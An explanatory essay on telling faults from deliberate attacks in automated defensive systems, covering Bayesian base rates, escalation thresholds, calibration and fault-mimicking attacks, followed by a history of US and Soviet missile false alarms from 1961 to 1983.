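# How automated defensive systems should tell accidents and natural faults from deliberate attack

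## Why faults and attacks are hard to tell apart

Automated defensive systems monitor for danger and then warn people or act on their own. Examples include missile-warning computers, power station alarms, and the software that guards company networks, which now includes AI agents that investigate alerts and carry out countermeasures. These systems all rely on signs that something has gone wrong, but a broken part or a careless operator can produce the same signs as a deliberate attack. The right response to one is often the wrong response to the other.

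A water-level sensor on a floodgate might report two metres while the painted scale beside it shows three. Weed may have fouled the sensor, in which case cleaning or replacing it solves the problem. But someone may instead have got into the control network and be sending false values in the sensor's place. If the operator then replaces the sensor, the intruder still has access and the gate keeps opening and closing on false readings, which the operator now trusts more because the sensor is new. Conversely, an operator who mistakes weed for an intruder may disconnect the control network and call in investigators, delaying ships when the sensor only needed cleaning.

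A fault is an unintended cause of abnormal behaviour, such as a broken part, a software bug, a human mistake or a natural event. An attack is a deliberate attempt to harm, disrupt or gain unauthorised access to a system. Mistaking a fault or harmless event for an attack is a hostile-attribution error, and mistaking an attack for either of those is a missed attack.

Technical papers use these terms differently. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of research on machines that join computing to physical processes, counts attacks as one kind of fault. It also separates out cases in which nothing has broken and nobody has attacked, such as a drone that becomes unstable because it takes on a heavier load while its software keeps the old control settings. Under the definitions above, that is a fault because nobody intended it.

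It helps to separate three questions: whether something is abnormal, whether someone caused it deliberately, and, if so, who did. The third question, attribution, makes sense only once the question of intent has an answer.

Most anomaly detectors compare measurements with a model of normal behaviour, derived from physics or past data, and raise an alarm when the difference is too large, without determining the cause. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, make this point about the solar panels, batteries and vehicle chargers that electricity companies coordinate by software. The companies leave the diagnosis to teams of analysts, who compare physical measurements with software records largely by hand. Ahsan and colleagues automate part of that work with a method that traces a suspect measurement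 through the control software, back to its source and forward to the command it produced, and then compares the path with known patterns of attack and failure. They tested it on five cases, including one that shows how it can identify the wrong cause. The cases show that the method can work, but five are too few to establish how often.

In *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (industrial control systems), Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) asked 19 researchers, security experts and plant engineers whether they had any way to tell an attack from a fault. Eighteen had either adopted no such method or never come across an algorithm that was even nearly reliable. The sample is small, but the result is lopsided enough to matter. The paper also shows pressure readings from a test network of water pipes, one set from a staged leak attack and one from a fault that resembled a leak. A statistical detector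 could not distinguish the two sets.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose engineers build a detector that fires on 99% of attacks and only 1% of faults. The probability that an alarm indicates an attack still depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of attacks among all the events the system has to judge.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer most simply in terms of odds:

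odds of attack after the evidence = odds of attack before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under an attack than under a fault. For this detector it is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. If one anomaly in 10,000 is an attack, the odds of an attack before the alarm are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 99 gives odds of about 1 to 101, so the probability of an attack after the alarm is just under 1%.

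If a million anomalies include 100 attacks and 999,900 faults, a detector that flags 99% of the attacks and 1% of the faults raises 10,098 alarms, of which only 99 are attacks. This happens even when the detector is working properly, because 1% of the faults far outnumber the attacks. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, and it applies to any search for rare attacks.

The same arithmetic explains how a system can perform well in the laboratory but mislead in the field. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and faults because real attacks are scarce. An alarm correctly implies a 99% chance of attack in that population, but only a 1% chance in the field, where attacks are much rarer than faults. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a formula for converting a probability that is correct at one base rate into the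 correct probability at another. The formula assumes that attacks and faults each look the same in both settings and that only their proportions differ.

Interpreting an alarm also requires knowing the real base rate of attacks, which is hard. If one anomaly in 100 were an attack, there would be a 50% chance that the same alarm indicated an attack. Few organisations have enough confirmed attacks in their own records to tell whether their rate is that high, and the rate can jump when a war starts or a criminal group starts targeting an industry.

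### When a response is worth its cost

A 1% chance of attack may still be a good reason to act. Let p be the probability of attack, C_F the cost of responding to a fault, and C_M the cost of not responding to an attack. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_M. Responding is cheaper when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to

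p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, the probability of attack above which a given response is worth its expected cost. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the same expression for classifiers in general, following Elkan.

The derivation assigns no loss to correct decisions, although responding to a real attack causes some loss. This is harmless as long as C_M is the loss from doing nothing minus the loss that remains when one responds. People easily get this wrong. Elkan points to a well-known bank-loan dataset whose cost table assigns zero cost to refusing a bad borrower and one unit to refusing a good one, though the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

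Disconnecting an office laptop from the network for an hour is a cheap, reversible response. It costs perhaps 100 dollars in lost work if nothing was wrong, whereas leaving a real intruder on the laptop costs 20,000 dollars. Disconnecting is therefore worthwhile when the chance of attack is above 100 / 20,100, or about 0.5%. If an alarm means a 1% chance of attack, the security team should disconnect the laptop, even though this will usually prove unnecessary.

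Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains panic attacks and other bodily defences by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed threat. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories, and failing to flee from a lion is as bad as losing 10,000, then fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms. That figure holds only for noises right at the threshold, since louder and more lion-like noises will more often be lions. Even so, frequent false alarms can be a sign of a well-adjusted system when responding does little harm.

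Shutting down a whole plant requires much stronger evidence. Ahmed and colleagues describe plants that stop for hours when someone identifies an attack, whereas maintenance crews deal with many faults while the process keeps running. Suppose a needless shutdown costs 500,000 dollars and a real attack would do 500,000 dollars of avoidable damage. A shutdown is then justified only if the probability of an attack is at least 50%. Reaching that probability from a base rate of one in 10,000 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9,999, about a hundred times that of the alarm.

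Escalation means a response that raises the stakes for others or is hard to undo, such as isolating a plant, accusing a state or striking back. For escalation, C_F has to include the harm to innocent people and the harm from any retaliation by them. If C_F is nine times C_M, the threshold is 90%.

The formula does not supply these costs, and experienced people may not accept the thresholds it gives. The same calculation has been used in medicine for decades to decide when to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports a calculated threshold of around 2–3% for treating one form of tuberculosis, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation is that doctors mind causing a death by treatment more than failing to prevent one. In a Rwandan study, adding cost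 and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, which closes only part of the gap. Whoever sets a machine's threshold must decide whether such reluctance is a mistake to correct or a cost that the formula left out.

### Waiting, and what delay costs

Besides responding or not responding, a defender can often look for more evidence. An automated system can do this through abstention, which means it explicitly outputs "cannot tell" and triggers a search for evidence instead of giving a verdict. Without abstention, the system has to label every event, including the doubtful ones.

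Evidence is worth gathering only if it could change the decision, a rule that *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* states for medical tests. In the plant example, suppose that an inspection of the controllers detects 90% of real attacks and wrongly reports an attack in 5% of faults. After one alarm, the probability of attack is about 1%. If the inspection finds signs of intrusion, the probability rises to 15%, still far below the 50% that would justify a shutdown. The inspection therefore can't change the decision about whether to shut down, though it may well help in choosing a milder response. It could change that decision if the probability before the inspection were between about 5% and 90%. Above 90%, an attack would remain more likely than not even if the inspection found nothing.

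Those figures hold only if waiting does no harm. If half of the avoidable damage happens during the inspection, the range in which waiting makes sense shrinks to between 10% and 63%.

Doctors' choices show the same pattern. De Rooij and colleagues report a survey in which doctors decided what to do about hypothetical HIV patients who might have tuberculosis. For stable patients in hospital, their answers implied that testing was worthwhile when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8% and 97%. For unstable patients, the range was 0.08% to 23%, and above 23% doctors should treat at once.

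Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, study when to act on a suspected intrusion in a computer network. Their simulated defender has one action, blocking the gateway, which ends any intrusion but also cuts off every customer. At each step it receives counts of alerts and login attempts, updates the probability that an intrusion is under way, and compares the value of blocking now with the expected value of continuing. The best policy is to block once that probability reaches a threshold, and a learning algorithm came close to this policy by trial and error.

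The simulation makes detection easier than it is in practice in one respect, because an intrusion begins with a probability of 20% at every step. After one step, an observation only four times as likely during an intrusion as without one raises the defender's estimated probability of intrusion to 50%. Real defenders start from a much lower probability. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) later evaluated strategies of this kind on an emulated copy of a network, which makes the measurements more realistic but does not establish how often real attacks occur.

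### Common cause and calibration

Collecting more alarms can raise the probability from 1% to about 50%, but only if the detectors err independently of each other. In that case, two detectors as good as the one above give a probability of 49.5% when both fire, and three give 99% when all fire.

Two alarms are often not independent evidence, commonly because one failure produces several symptoms that look unrelated. Ahmed and colleagues mention a motorised valve at the inlet of a tank. When the valve fails, the flow sensor next to it also shows abnormal readings, so one broken valve can set off two alarms. When applying Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for the second alarm must therefore be conditioned on the first. If every fault that sets off the first detector also sets off the second, the second alarm adds almost no evidence of an attack, and the probability of attack stays at 1% instead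 of rising to 49.5%, as it would if the alarms were independent.

This is a known weakness of naive Bayesian classifiers, which multiply likelihood ratios as if all the evidence were independent. Elkan notes that their probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, even though they tend to rank cases in the right order. So such a classifier may be good at choosing which alarm an analyst should read next and still be a poor basis for deciding whether to shut anything down.

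A threshold requires calibrated probabilities. When a calibrated system gives events a 20% chance of being attacks, about 20% of them are attacks. Ling and Sheng point out that methods that use the cost formula rely on accurate probabilities. If only 5% of the events that a system rates at 50% are attacks, a plant that shuts down on those ratings does so needlessly 19 times in 20.

Calibration is not enough, because a system must also separate attacks from faults. If one anomaly in 10,000 is an attack, a system that gives every anomaly a 0.01% probability of being one is perfectly calibrated but useless. Ling and Sheng describe a method that does not need accurate probabilities. It ranks cases by their estimated probability and finds the best cut-off by testing on past examples. This works for credit cards, where there are many past frauds to test on, but is much less help to a dam operator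 who has never had a confirmed attack.

### Attackers who imitate faults

The analysis so far treats the likelihood ratio as a fixed property of the evidence, which is reasonable for faults. Bearings wear out in much the same way whether or not anyone is monitoring them, so engineers can apply statistics from past failures to future ones. But an attacker can study the detector and choose evidence that looks like a fault. If the imitation is perfect, a detector that fired on 99% of past attacks will fire on only 1% of new ones, the same rate as for faults. Its likelihood ratio falls from 99 down to 1, so an alarm no longer helps distinguish attacks from faults.

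Many proposed rules of thumb for telling faults from attacks are unreliable. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that faults tend to be sudden and brief while attacks last longer, and that several devices changing state together points to an attack. The first rule fails for some ordinary faults because, as Bulusu notes, sensors drift slowly. Under the second, a failed power supply can look like an attack because it also changes several devices at once. An attacker who knows either rule can work around it. Bulusu describes disturbances that attackers shape to match the random noise the control software expects. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, fed normal-looking readings to the operators.

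Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, state the problem geometrically. They model a machine whose condition changes over time according to

ẋ = Ax + Bu + η

where x is the machine's condition, ẋ its rate of change, u the commands that it receives, and η an unexplained disturbance. The matrix A describes how the machine behaves when left alone, and B how commands affect it. An attacker who tampers with commands can only push the machine in directions that commands can reach, so the disturbance has the form Bα, where α is the false command. A fault of size f has the form Ef, where E describes how known faults act on the machine. Roy and Dey estimate η from measurements and compute its distance from the set of possible attacks minus its distance from the set of possible faults. A negative result indicates an attack, a positive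 one a fault, and zero means that the two are indistinguishable.

In Roy and Dey's simulation, commands push the machine's two state variables in the proportion 3 to 2, and faults push them in the proportion 2 to 5. A disturbance of (2, 5) lies on the fault line and about 3.05 units from the attack line, so it is classified as a fault. Because the two lines meet only at zero, an attacker confined to that one command channel cannot imitate the fault exactly. Where the sets of possible fault and attack disturbances overlap beyond zero, an attacker can do so, which Roy and Dey call a fault-mimicking cyberattack. A better estimate of η would not help there, because the fault and the attack produce the same disturbance.

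The method also assumes that nobody has falsified the measurements and that faults and attacks never occur together. Either assumption can fail, because a capable attacker would try to falsify the measurements and an opportunist might attack during a breakdown.

Imitating a fault takes the attacker extra work. A false flow reading is more convincing if the apparent state of the upstream valve is consistent with it, so the attacker has to compromise the valve as well, while a genuine sensor fault involves no such coordination. Network records may show the tampering even when the physical readings look innocent, which is why Ahsan and colleagues combine the two. Evidence is most useful when it comes from a channel the attacker would have had trouble reaching, so a log with no sign of intrusion is very weak evidence if the intruder could have edited it.

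### Hostile attribution bias in people and machines

The hostile-attribution error takes its name from hostile attribution bias, the psychological term for the tendency to read hostile intent into ambiguous or harmless behaviour. Nasby, Hayden and DePaulo coined the term in 1980, and Kenneth Dodge did much of the early work on it with children. In the usual task, adapted from Nicki Crick and Dodge, a child hears a story in which something bad happens to a character and another child's intentions are unclear, then says why the other child did it. Aggressive children give hostile explanations more often than their peers. According to *A Systematic Review of the Evidence for Impaired Cognitive Theory of Mind*, Dodge and colleagues also found more hostile attributions among physically abused children, though only three of the review's seven studies of maltreated children found the bias.

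*The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ)* (Combs, Penn and colleagues, 2007) introduced a version for adults with 15 short scenes. Five are clearly intentional, five are accidental and five are ambiguous, such as walking past teenagers who start to laugh. Among 322 students, answers to the ambiguous scenes were the most consistently related to paranoia. The questionnaire separately scores how people explain what happened, how much blame they assign and what they say they would do about it.

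Only part of this carries over to machines. Anger and a history of abuse have no obvious counterpart in an intrusion detector. The psychological bias is a person's lasting tendency, which researchers measure by comparing them with other people, often using stories that have no correct answer. A hostile-attribution error is a single wrong judgement about an event that had a real cause, and even an unbiased system will make some. The nearest equivalent of the bias in a machine is miscalibration in which the stated probabilities of attack are regularly too high.

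Scoring the explanation separately from the reaction is the more useful idea to borrow. A system that disconnects a laptop over a 1% chance of attack makes a hostile-attribution error if it logs the event as an attack, but not if it records the chance as 1%, even if the cause turns out to be a faulty update.

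## False warnings of missile attack, 1961 to 1995

A wrong judgement about intent could do more harm in missile warning than anywhere else. A government that mistakes a fault for an attack might launch nuclear weapons at a country that has done nothing, and one that dismisses a real attack might lose its leaders, its command posts and many of its missiles within half an hour. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both built networks of satellites, radars and computers to detect launches early, and both had false alarms. The American alarms of June 1980 left the fullest record, because two senators investigated them within months and the government later declassified many of the papers.

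### Two kinds of sensor, three kinds of conference

In 1980 four American command posts watched for missiles. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data from all the sensors. It passed its results to the other three: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland.

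*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of the Senate investigation, describes a network that could detect an attack in two physically different ways. Satellites picked up the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and some minutes later ground radars tracked the missile itself. A satellite may register a hot spot on the Earth's surface as a rocket motor, but radars will then find no object in flight. Natural causes that trigger a false detection by one kind of sensor therefore rarely trigger one by the other.

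Suppose each kind of sensor would miss one mass attack in 100, and the misses are independent. Both would then miss the same attack one time in 10,000. If the only fault were in a computer, both would almost always detect nothing. An officer who initially thought an attack was as likely as not should lower the probability to about 0.01% if both sensors are working and detect nothing.

SAC and the Pentagon could make this comparison themselves. The satellites, and the coastal radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four command posts. NORAD's analysis arrived separately, so the duty officers had one display fed by the sensors and another fed by NORAD's computers. The other radars, including the northern ones used to detect intercontinental missiles, sent their data only to NORAD.

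When anything resembled a launch, the duty officers at the four posts joined a missile display conference to compare their data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference would bring in the president.

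Hart and Goldwater count 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. For the first half of 1980 they count 2,159 and 69. That makes about seven conferences a day for 18 months, none of which concerned an actual attack. Officers convened four threat assessment conferences in the same period, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

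Two of the four threat assessments began with real objects. In October 1979 a radar detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a launch report. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The White House military aide Odom (1980) reported the next day, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The officers ended that conference after about five minutes, once they knew the impact points.

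The conference figures cover only physical events and changes to the sensors. NORAD told the senators that its computers and communications equipment also sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of this before June 1980. The officers therefore had a great deal of experience with sensor detections that turned out not to be missiles, but very little with false warnings generated by computer faults.

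### Three false alarms in ten days

On 28 May 1980 the warning display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles, and at nearly the same moment the display at the alternate centre in Maryland showed 9,000. Both displays cleared after about six seconds. The duty officers took no action and NORAD began a technical investigation, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter.

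The second alarm, on 3 June, lasted half an hour. The timetable below combines that memorandum with *3/6 June False Indications*, a chronology that Budura (1980) prepared at NORAD. Times are measured from the first false display, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

| Minutes | False displays | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, rising to 200 within seconds | |
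| 2 | | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 14 | Soon afterwards: 220 intercontinental missiles, all "already impacted" | Pentagon duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 15 | | NORAD judges the data false |
| 24 | | Pentagon duty officer convenes a threat assessment conference |
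| 26 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| About 29 | | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | | SAC ends its alert |

The bombers did not take off. SAC's commander had the crews shut down their engines soon after the first display cleared, but stay in their aircraft. At Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war taxied into position for take-off and held there, according to a fact sheet that the national security adviser, Brzezinski (1980), sent to the Pentagon.

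The accounts differ on some points. Hart and Goldwater say that SAC telephoned NORAD almost at once and was told that NORAD had no sign of a launch. Neither Budura nor the Pentagon memorandum mentions the call. If it happened when the senators say it did, SAC had already heard this when it started its engines. The senators also say that the Pacific aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, but by Budura's times it took off two or three minutes before.

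After 3 June NORAD set up its computers as they had been that night, hoping to reproduce the error and find its source. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. SAC sent its crews to start their engines again. NORAD immediately said that it had no confidence in the displays, and the missile display conference closed about four minutes after the first false count. SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes. Engineers had added a software check for a repeat of the error, but it did not catch this one in time.

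Official accounts differ on how far the response to this third alarm went. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, puts the response below that level. Hart and Goldwater list no such conference either, so GAO's entry is probably a mistake.

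### A cheap chip and a message that looked live

Investigators traced all three alarms to a communications multiplexer, a small computer that formatted NORAD's results as messages and sent them to the other command posts. They blamed one integrated circuit inside it. The chip cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers on the alarms.

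A broken chip could cause a false warning because of how NORAD tested its lines. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to show that the circuits were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s in messages to different command posts, turning routine line checks into reports of 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles.

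NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so it never showed a false missile. NORAD also could not see what it was sending to the others. The officers responsible for judging whether an attack was under way saw no missiles on their screens, while their colleagues in Nebraska and Washington saw hundreds on theirs.

The chip does not account for all the errors, since changing zeros into 2s can't produce the 6 missiles that the Pentagon saw on 6 June or the 9,000 that appeared in Maryland on 28 May. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. Budura records the same computer configuration in all three events, which is strong evidence against the multiplexer, but the evidence that one chip produced every false number is weaker.

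NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and the command posts opened a permanent voice line so that they could check suspicious displays with each other. Later, line checks became ordinary communications tests that no longer resembled a warning. New programs traced each message through the system to confirm that the output matched the input, and NORAD gained a display of its own outgoing messages. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the bombers on any indication of attack, but now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first under most conditions.

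GAO concluded that the June failures were preventable and blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. That seems a better diagnosis than the faulty chip, because some of so many components were bound to fail, but only the message format allowed a failure to look like an attack. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan accuses defence officials of blaming cheap chips and individual mistakes for faults of organisation and design. In 1985 GAO told Congress that NORAD's false events were continuing.

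### Why closing the alarm took 32 minutes

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. If the attack of 3 June had been real, the first missiles would have landed before the conference ended.

Doubt about whether the attack was real can't explain the delay. Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that the right people had recognised the warning as false within two or three minutes. Air Force staff gave the senators' investigators three reasons for disbelieving it: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sequence that a real launch would produce, and the attack shown differed from one command post to another.

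The common cause produced random errors, so the displays at the command posts contradicted one another. This disagreement was especially useful because a common cause usually makes a false alarm more convincing.

But the officers had no quick way to use what they knew to end the alarm. The false numbers kept returning after the displays had cleared, and each new count was formally a new warning. The Pentagon took fourteen minutes to convene even the lowest conference, although SAC had sent out its crews after two. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer then convened the threat assessment conference "as a way of terminating the incident" and to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. He thus raised the alarm a level in order to end it, and the higher level automatically set an airborne command post in motion. According to the Pentagon memorandum, however, the conference moved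 up after the displays showed 220 missiles as having already landed, and only then asked NORAD for an assessment. Either way, NORAD had judged the data false about nine minutes before the conference moved up.

The procedures told officers what to do if the display showed missiles, but not what to do if the display stopped making sense. An entry for that case would have let them abstain from relying on one source of evidence by saying, "We do not trust this display, we don't know why it is doing this, and until someone repairs it we will rely on the sensors." By 6 June everyone at NORAD knew that the equipment was generating false attacks, and NORAD was deliberately running it in that state. The equipment was about as likely to show 2,000 missiles without an attack as with one. SAC, following its procedure, still treated the count as new evidence and sent the crews running to their aircraft.

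A serious objection to making distrust easy is that officers might also dismiss a real warning. An enemy who could make the displays malfunction might hope for this. Hart and Goldwater ask whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a true one. The answer is to distrust the faulty channel but keep watching the others for an attack. The satellites and radars would still have detected a real launch on 6 June, and a checklist could have required SAC to rely on them alone.

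The senators also doubted that any checklist could cover every scenario, and asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between following the list and using their judgement. In June, the officers correctly concluded within minutes that the warning was false, but then spent half an hour carrying out steps designed for a real attack, which suggests that they had too little authority to act on their judgement.

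SAC's readiness to act on so little evidence is easier to defend. Brown explained to Carter that bombers waiting on the ground must go to a higher state of alert on any missile warning, however unlikely, or an attack might catch them there. Starting engines does little harm and is easy to undo, so the threshold for it should be very low. But checking a second display takes only seconds, and the later instruction to do so implied that SAC had the time. The alert might also have been noticed. Journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert, raise their own and set off a chain reaction. One official could only express hope that the Soviet system was as secure as the American one.

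Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was never close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, and nothing in the declassified papers contradicts them. Sagan replies that if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false display, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, officials might have been more nervous and gone further. Brown's figure of 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year makes a coinciding test quite possible. In a crisis, the officers would also have had good reason to think an attack more likely from the outset, so the same evidence would have left them less certain that the alarm was false.

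### Test data in the live system

The false alarm of 9 November 1979 began when software simulating a Soviet attack, running as a test on NORAD's computers, sent its output to the live warning displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. The scenario was designed to resemble a real attack, so officers lacked one of the clues that helped during the alarm the following June. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes displays that unmistakably showed an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles.

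On November 9, 1979, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, according to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), which passed on to Brzezinski the explanation that Brown had written for Carter. The radars and satellites were working normally, but the radars detected no missiles and the satellites detected no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such contradictions within a minute, and on that basis a threat assessment conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says reaching that judgment took eight minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off. The president was not aboard.

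Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, gave a more frightening account, which he had second-hand from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. He called a third time, one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places these calls in November 1979. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, places them on 3 June 1980, and the hour fits that date, when the first false display came at 2:26 a.m. If the account is right, on either date, Brzezinski heard the number of missiles well before he heard the duty officers' reasons for disbelieving it.

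Soviet officers made the same kind of mistake. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how a unit commander at a radar site in the Far East demonstrated the system to a visiting party official in January 1978. The commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling anyone higher up. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

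In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognised the error and ignored the order. That was fortunate in this case, but it might worry a government that relies on prompt obedience to a genuine order.

### September 1983

The best-known false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, at the command centre south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier. Relations between East and West were bad. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe, and NATO was planning an exercise centred on the use of tactical nuclear weapons (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000).

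A computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, usually put at four, which was enough to change the warning to "missile attack". The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but they also found no sign of missiles in the picture from the satellite's sensors. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told the next command centre that the alarm was false.

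Petrov later explained that a surprise attack seemed unlikely, even in a tense year, and that an American attack would not consist of a handful of missiles. The system was also new and known to give false alarms. In terms of Bayes' rule, he judged that attacks had a low base rate, that a real one would rarely produce this pattern, and that the detector's alarms were weak evidence. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing. At first this was only weak evidence of a false alarm, because missiles would have taken some minutes more to come within the radars' range.

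The argument from numbers is the most famous of these reasons and also the easiest for an enemy to exploit. Petrov's rule was sound for telling a fault from the large attack that everyone expected, but an enemy who knew that Soviet officers would dismiss five missiles might open with five, aimed at Moscow.

A military commission later found that the software had wrongly processed the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. The accepted explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds towards the satellite, whose sensor registered the glare as the heat of rocket motors. This helps explain why the crew's checks found nothing, since they tested for broken parts and none had broken.

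Podvig disputes the popular claim that Petrov's decision alone kept the false alarm from causing a nuclear war. He writes that the computer had apparently already sent the alarm up the chain of command as far as the General Staff, so Petrov could not have stopped it. Alarms reached that level fairly regularly. Officers there would probably have recognised this one as false anyway, and no evidence suggests that they were considering acting on it. Petrov's report helped them reach the right conclusion, but several other people and procedures could still have prevented a launch.

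Podvig's case is persuasive, but almost no documents on Soviet alarms have come to light, and historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Because the General Staff released so little, the lack of evidence that it considered responding means less. The high command did take the event seriously enough to appoint a special commission that reported to the defence minister. Podvig's argument is stronger on what the Soviet Union would have done even if its generals had believed the alarm.

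### Waiting for the first explosions

According to Podvig, Soviet planners in the late 1960s chose to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. They considered and rejected launching missiles as soon as the warning system reported an attack, though many accounts of 1983 assume that this was Soviet policy.

In peacetime the Soviet launch system could not physically carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the General Staff's duty officer would set up a conference call among the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they could use portable terminals, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases", to send a preliminary command that connected the channels for a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally by detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after that, and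 they could still decide against it, for instance if a single missile had arrived and looked like an accident.

An explosion is about the best evidence of an attack, since no computer fault, solar glare or training tape can produce one. But waiting for one means that many people die before the attack is confirmed. The Soviet Union could consider waiting because it would still be able to retaliate. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. According to an estimate in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Acting on the warning alone would also have gained little, because Soviet radars were too close to home to give the leadership much time.

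American officials saw their own position differently. Hart and Goldwater stress that missiles from submarines could arrive quickly and destroy many of the radars and command posts, which made the first few minutes very important. The two governments faced the same ambiguous evidence, but delay was more dangerous for one than for the other, and the one that could wait more safely had less need to judge each alarm correctly.

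In the early 1980s the Soviet military began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, though by Podvig's account it would have waited for the first explosions. Engineers had also built a backup called Perimeter, whose command missiles could carry a launch order straight to the silos if the leadership was dead. Planners discussed letting it act without any human decision, but Podvig finds that it never operated in that mode. Launching on warning alone remained technically possible throughout. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed "reliable data" on a missile launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording may serve mainly to leave an attacker uncertain, but if Russia did move to launching on warning, every false alarm would become more dangerous.

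### Lost lines, a solar storm and a research rocket

In June 1980 the equipment reported missiles that didn't exist, but the false warning on 24 November 1961 came from a loss of communications. SAC headquarters lost contact with NORAD and with the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland at the same time. The lines were supposed to follow separate routes, so their simultaneous failure looked much more like an attack than a coincidence. If two independent lines are each dead for one hour in 1,000, both will be dead together for only one hour in a million.

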